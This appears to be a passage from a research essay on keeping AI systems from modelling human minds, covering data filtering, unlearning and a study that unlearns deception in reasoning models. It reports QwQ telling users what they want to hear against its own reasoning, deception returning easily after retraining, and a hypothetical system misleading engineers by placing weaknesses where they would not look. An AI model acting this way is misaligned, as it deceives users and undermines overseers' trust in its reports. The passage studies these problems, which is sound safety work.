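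Another problem, which Shah discussed in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, is that human oversight teaches a system about humans. Developers may be able to make a system safer by inspecting how it thinks during training and correcting what they don't like. But a system that learns to satisfy its overseers learns what they notice and approve of. Developers who want it to stay ignorant of people would have to give up this kind of oversight.

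Garrabrant answered that there are two separate risks. A system that understands people might manipulate them, and a system that nobody oversees closely might learn to think in dangerous ways. He thinks both deserve work and that far fewer people work on the first. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't address Shah's objection that the resulting systems would be much less useful. Shah did agree that AI is worth steering towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

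Others in the original discussion defended the idea as a temporary measure. The developers of the first very capable systems will have little experience with them and probably little time, so they have the most to gain from postponing a hard problem.

### Training only on science and engineering

The most thorough way to keep a system from learning about people is to train it on data that doesn't include them. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger describes "STEM AI", which would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also inspect its internal activity to make sure it wasn't modelling anything else. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training a system in a virtual world, which they think is much less likely to produce models of humans than training on text and video made by people.

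The theorems about competent agents don't rule out a capable AI without models of human minds, since they don't require an agent to track people's beliefs when its tasks never test for this. But such a system would be severely limited. It couldn't follow ordinary conversation or forecast an election. It would also miss many physical facts, because people have recorded most of what they know about places, machines and diseases in ordinary language. It might be able to prove theorems, but it would have no way to tell which ones people would find useful.

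A system could also relearn the ability from the material that remains. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. A system that learns to expect every number in an exam question to be relevant has learned something about examiners. Some critics concluded that avoiding human models is impossible, because nearly every practical concept reflects human interests. A defender replied that the aim is to avoid particular dangers, not every trace of humanity. That seems right, since knowing examiners' habits falls far short of knowing how to fool a reviewer.

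Shared mechanisms may be a more serious problem. If a model uses largely the same attention heads to track outdated beliefs and copied lists in Python, a system trained only on mathematics and code might already have much of what it needs to store and retrieve a person's outdated belief. It would still have to learn what people can see and how they act, but it could start learning this as soon as people gave it instructions and reacted to its answers.

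### Filtering social material out of text

Developers could instead train a model on general text after removing the social material. The model would keep ordinary language and many more facts, but text is a hard case because all of it has authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can predict the next word by inferring what sort of person probably wrote the text so far, including that person's beliefs and goals. If b stands for what the author might believe, the probability of the next word is

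P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(b | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, b)

where the sum runs over the possible beliefs. A model doesn't have to calculate this explicitly, but its predictions improve as they get closer to the result.

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. They would finish the sentence "As the candle burns, it gives off" differently from a modern chemist. A language model can predict the next word better if it infers which theory the author holds. A filter that looked for words such as "thinks" and "believes" would miss the chemist's sentence because it contains no such words.

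A model might manage this example with a cruder rule that links old-fashioned prose to the word "phlogiston". But models can pick up information about authors that the text doesn't state. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a study in which language models accurately inferred authors' age, gender and education, even from anonymised text. In another study, probes of a model's internal activity identified such traits with 80% average accuracy in real conversations. These findings concern traits, so they don't show that models represent authors' beliefs.

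A filter strict enough to deal with this would have to remove most letters, arguments, journalism and history. It might also harm the model's knowledge of the physical world, because a model that can't allow for mistaken authors has no good way to choose between a chemist who believes in phlogiston and one who doesn't. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would separate the fact that someone made a statement from whether it is true, since people can lie or be misguided.

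The obvious experiment is to train a language model on text with social content or language about mental states removed, then see what it can't do. A brief literature search found no model trained this way, though one may exist. In the nearest result, from *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), Sclar and colleagues further trained five copies of Llama 3.1, using sets of stories in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% required theory of mind. A high share was crucial for doing well on a separate false-belief test. But Llama 3.1 had already learned from ordinary text, so even the 0% copy had been trained on plenty of text about minds.

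### Why facts are easier to filter than skills

Developers have had more success with filtering out dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. To keep the models from learning facts related to biological weapons, they removed documents that contained at least two words or phrases from a list of telltale terms. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

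The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge possible answers to questions about these facts one at a time, yet showed no noticeable loss on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. But when given a passage containing the answer, they could use it well enough to help an attacker, because they had kept the general ability to read and apply facts they hadn't learned.

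Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, from training data while trying to keep biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model could with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. It scored near chance on two medical exams. It also got slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject, but no worse at other sciences or the humanities.

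Belief attribution is harder to separate from other subjects than medicine is from engineering, because stories, emails, legal arguments and bug reports all give practice in working out what someone else knows. Unlike a list of facts, a skill learned from one set of examples can also be used on another. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the passages it should remove from the training data. A fact that appears in 20 passages has about an 82% chance of disappearing completely. But if a billion passages give practice in tracking beliefs, ten million get through, and they all teach the same skill.

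Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from short French quotations in some of its English training documents. They also admit that their filter looks for text about medicine, which isn't always the text that makes a model better at medicine. This mismatch would probably be much greater for belief attribution, since a model could get useful practice from a passage that never mentions a mind.

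O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Belief attribution is an ability rather than a tendency, but a model can learn it, like toxicity, without any particular fact, so filtering may not work for it either.

One finding favours the filter. The models that learned to track beliefs did so only late in training, so if 99% of the practice were removed, training might end before the ability appeared. However, Rivière and colleagues also found that later training on sample answers and on people's or models' preferences between answers improved belief tracking. It helped most on the most informative passages, in which David missed the move and the last sentence avoids the word "thinks". This gives some support to Shah's point that training a system to satisfy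 its overseers teaches it about people, although this model had already been trained on unfiltered text.

A model might also infer what the filter had removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 extra training on the distances between "City 50337" and known cities. No document named the city, but the model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its food. Similarly, a model trained only on records of where people went and where objects were might infer a hidden variable, where each person last saw the object, that explains their journeys.

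A model trained on filtered text would have to invent the idea of a mistaken belief for itself, which would be harder than identifying Paris, a city GPT-3.5 already knew about. Treutlein and colleagues found that models, especially smaller ones, were unreliable at inferring complex hidden structure, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

### Removing the ability afterwards

Developers could also let a model learn everything and then remove its theory of mind. The model would keep the facts it had learned from social text, but the removal might damage other abilities that depend on the same parts. When Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled units that responded to belief stories, the damage was often greatest to entity tracking.

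Unlearning, which means retraining a model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or behaviour, also tends to be easy to reverse. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with a model that had learned medicine and then unlearned it. At the largest size, the unlearned model needed only a thirteenth as much medical text as the filtered model to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text about dangerous biology. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect, whereas their filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

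The scrambling method did improve on filtering in one way, by stopping models from using dangerous information given in the prompt. This matters for belief attribution because each story supplies its own facts about who saw what. To block the skill, a developer would have to stop the model from using those facts to infer beliefs, which seems hard to do without harming its use of the same facts for other purposes.

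### Removing a use of the ability

Kumar and Garrabrant worry largely about manipulation, which is one use of theory of mind. Working out what someone wrongly believes can help a teacher correct the mistake or a fraudster exploit it. Nguyen suggests unlearning as one way to reduce the risks of theory of mind while keeping its benefits. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, found that a model's claims about its own mind can change while its theory of mind stays intact, which suggests that some related behaviour is separable from the ability.

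Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove deception from two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1. They count an answer as deceptive if the model asserts something it doesn't hold true. In one example, QwQ's system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation) included an instruction to please the user. QwQ correctly recalled in its reasoning that Concorde was assembled in Filton, but then agreed with the user's wrong guess.

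The researchers collected questions that a model answered truthfully in a neutral setting but deceptively under pressure. One way to use these questions is to train the model to respond under pressure exactly as it did in the neutral setting. This removed nearly all the deception, but it also caused what Tang and Khanna call context blindness, in which the model starts to ignore its instructions. It revealed secrets it was meant to keep, such as a surprise planned for a friend. QwQ had followed the instruction "never use commas" 100% of the time, but after the training it did so only 20% of the time.

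The paper's own method, PACT, changes the training examples so that the model's reasoning before the truthful answer includes an acknowledgement of the pressure and a decision not to give in to it. PACT also trains the model to follow harmless instructions, including instructions to keep secrets.

| Model | Training | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, out of 30 | System instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
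| QwQ | None | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% |
| QwQ | Copy the neutral response | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% |
| QwQ | PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% |
| R1 version | None | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% |
| R1 version | Copy the neutral response | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% |
| R1 version | PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% |

Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed under either method, so those tests couldn't have revealed context blindness. An experimenter who removed belief attribution and then checked only such tests could miss similar damage.

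PACT comes close to removing one use of theory of mind while leaving the ability intact. The model still takes in what the user believes, and its reasoning under pressure mentions the user almost every time. But Tang and Khanna didn't give the models false-belief tasks, so we can't be sure that the models' theory of mind was unharmed. The models also deferred less to users who were right. On questions QwQ couldn't answer correctly by itself, the rate at which it accepted a correct suggestion fell from 82% to 30%.

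The deception also came back easily. After only ten training steps on deceptive answers to new questions, an automatic check flagged deception in 71.8% of QwQ's answers, up from 2.9%, and in 77.7% of the R1 version's, up from 6.8%. The same examples had much less effect on the original models, which became deceptive on 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. PACT therefore seems to have blocked the behaviour without erasing it. Tang and Khanna got a related method to resist the ten-step attack, but the models then responded even less to context.

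Even a permanent version wouldn't solve the problem of checking the transport design. A system that never says anything it believes is false could still persuade the engineers by describing its design's strengths at length and mentioning the weaknesses where the engineers are least likely to look.
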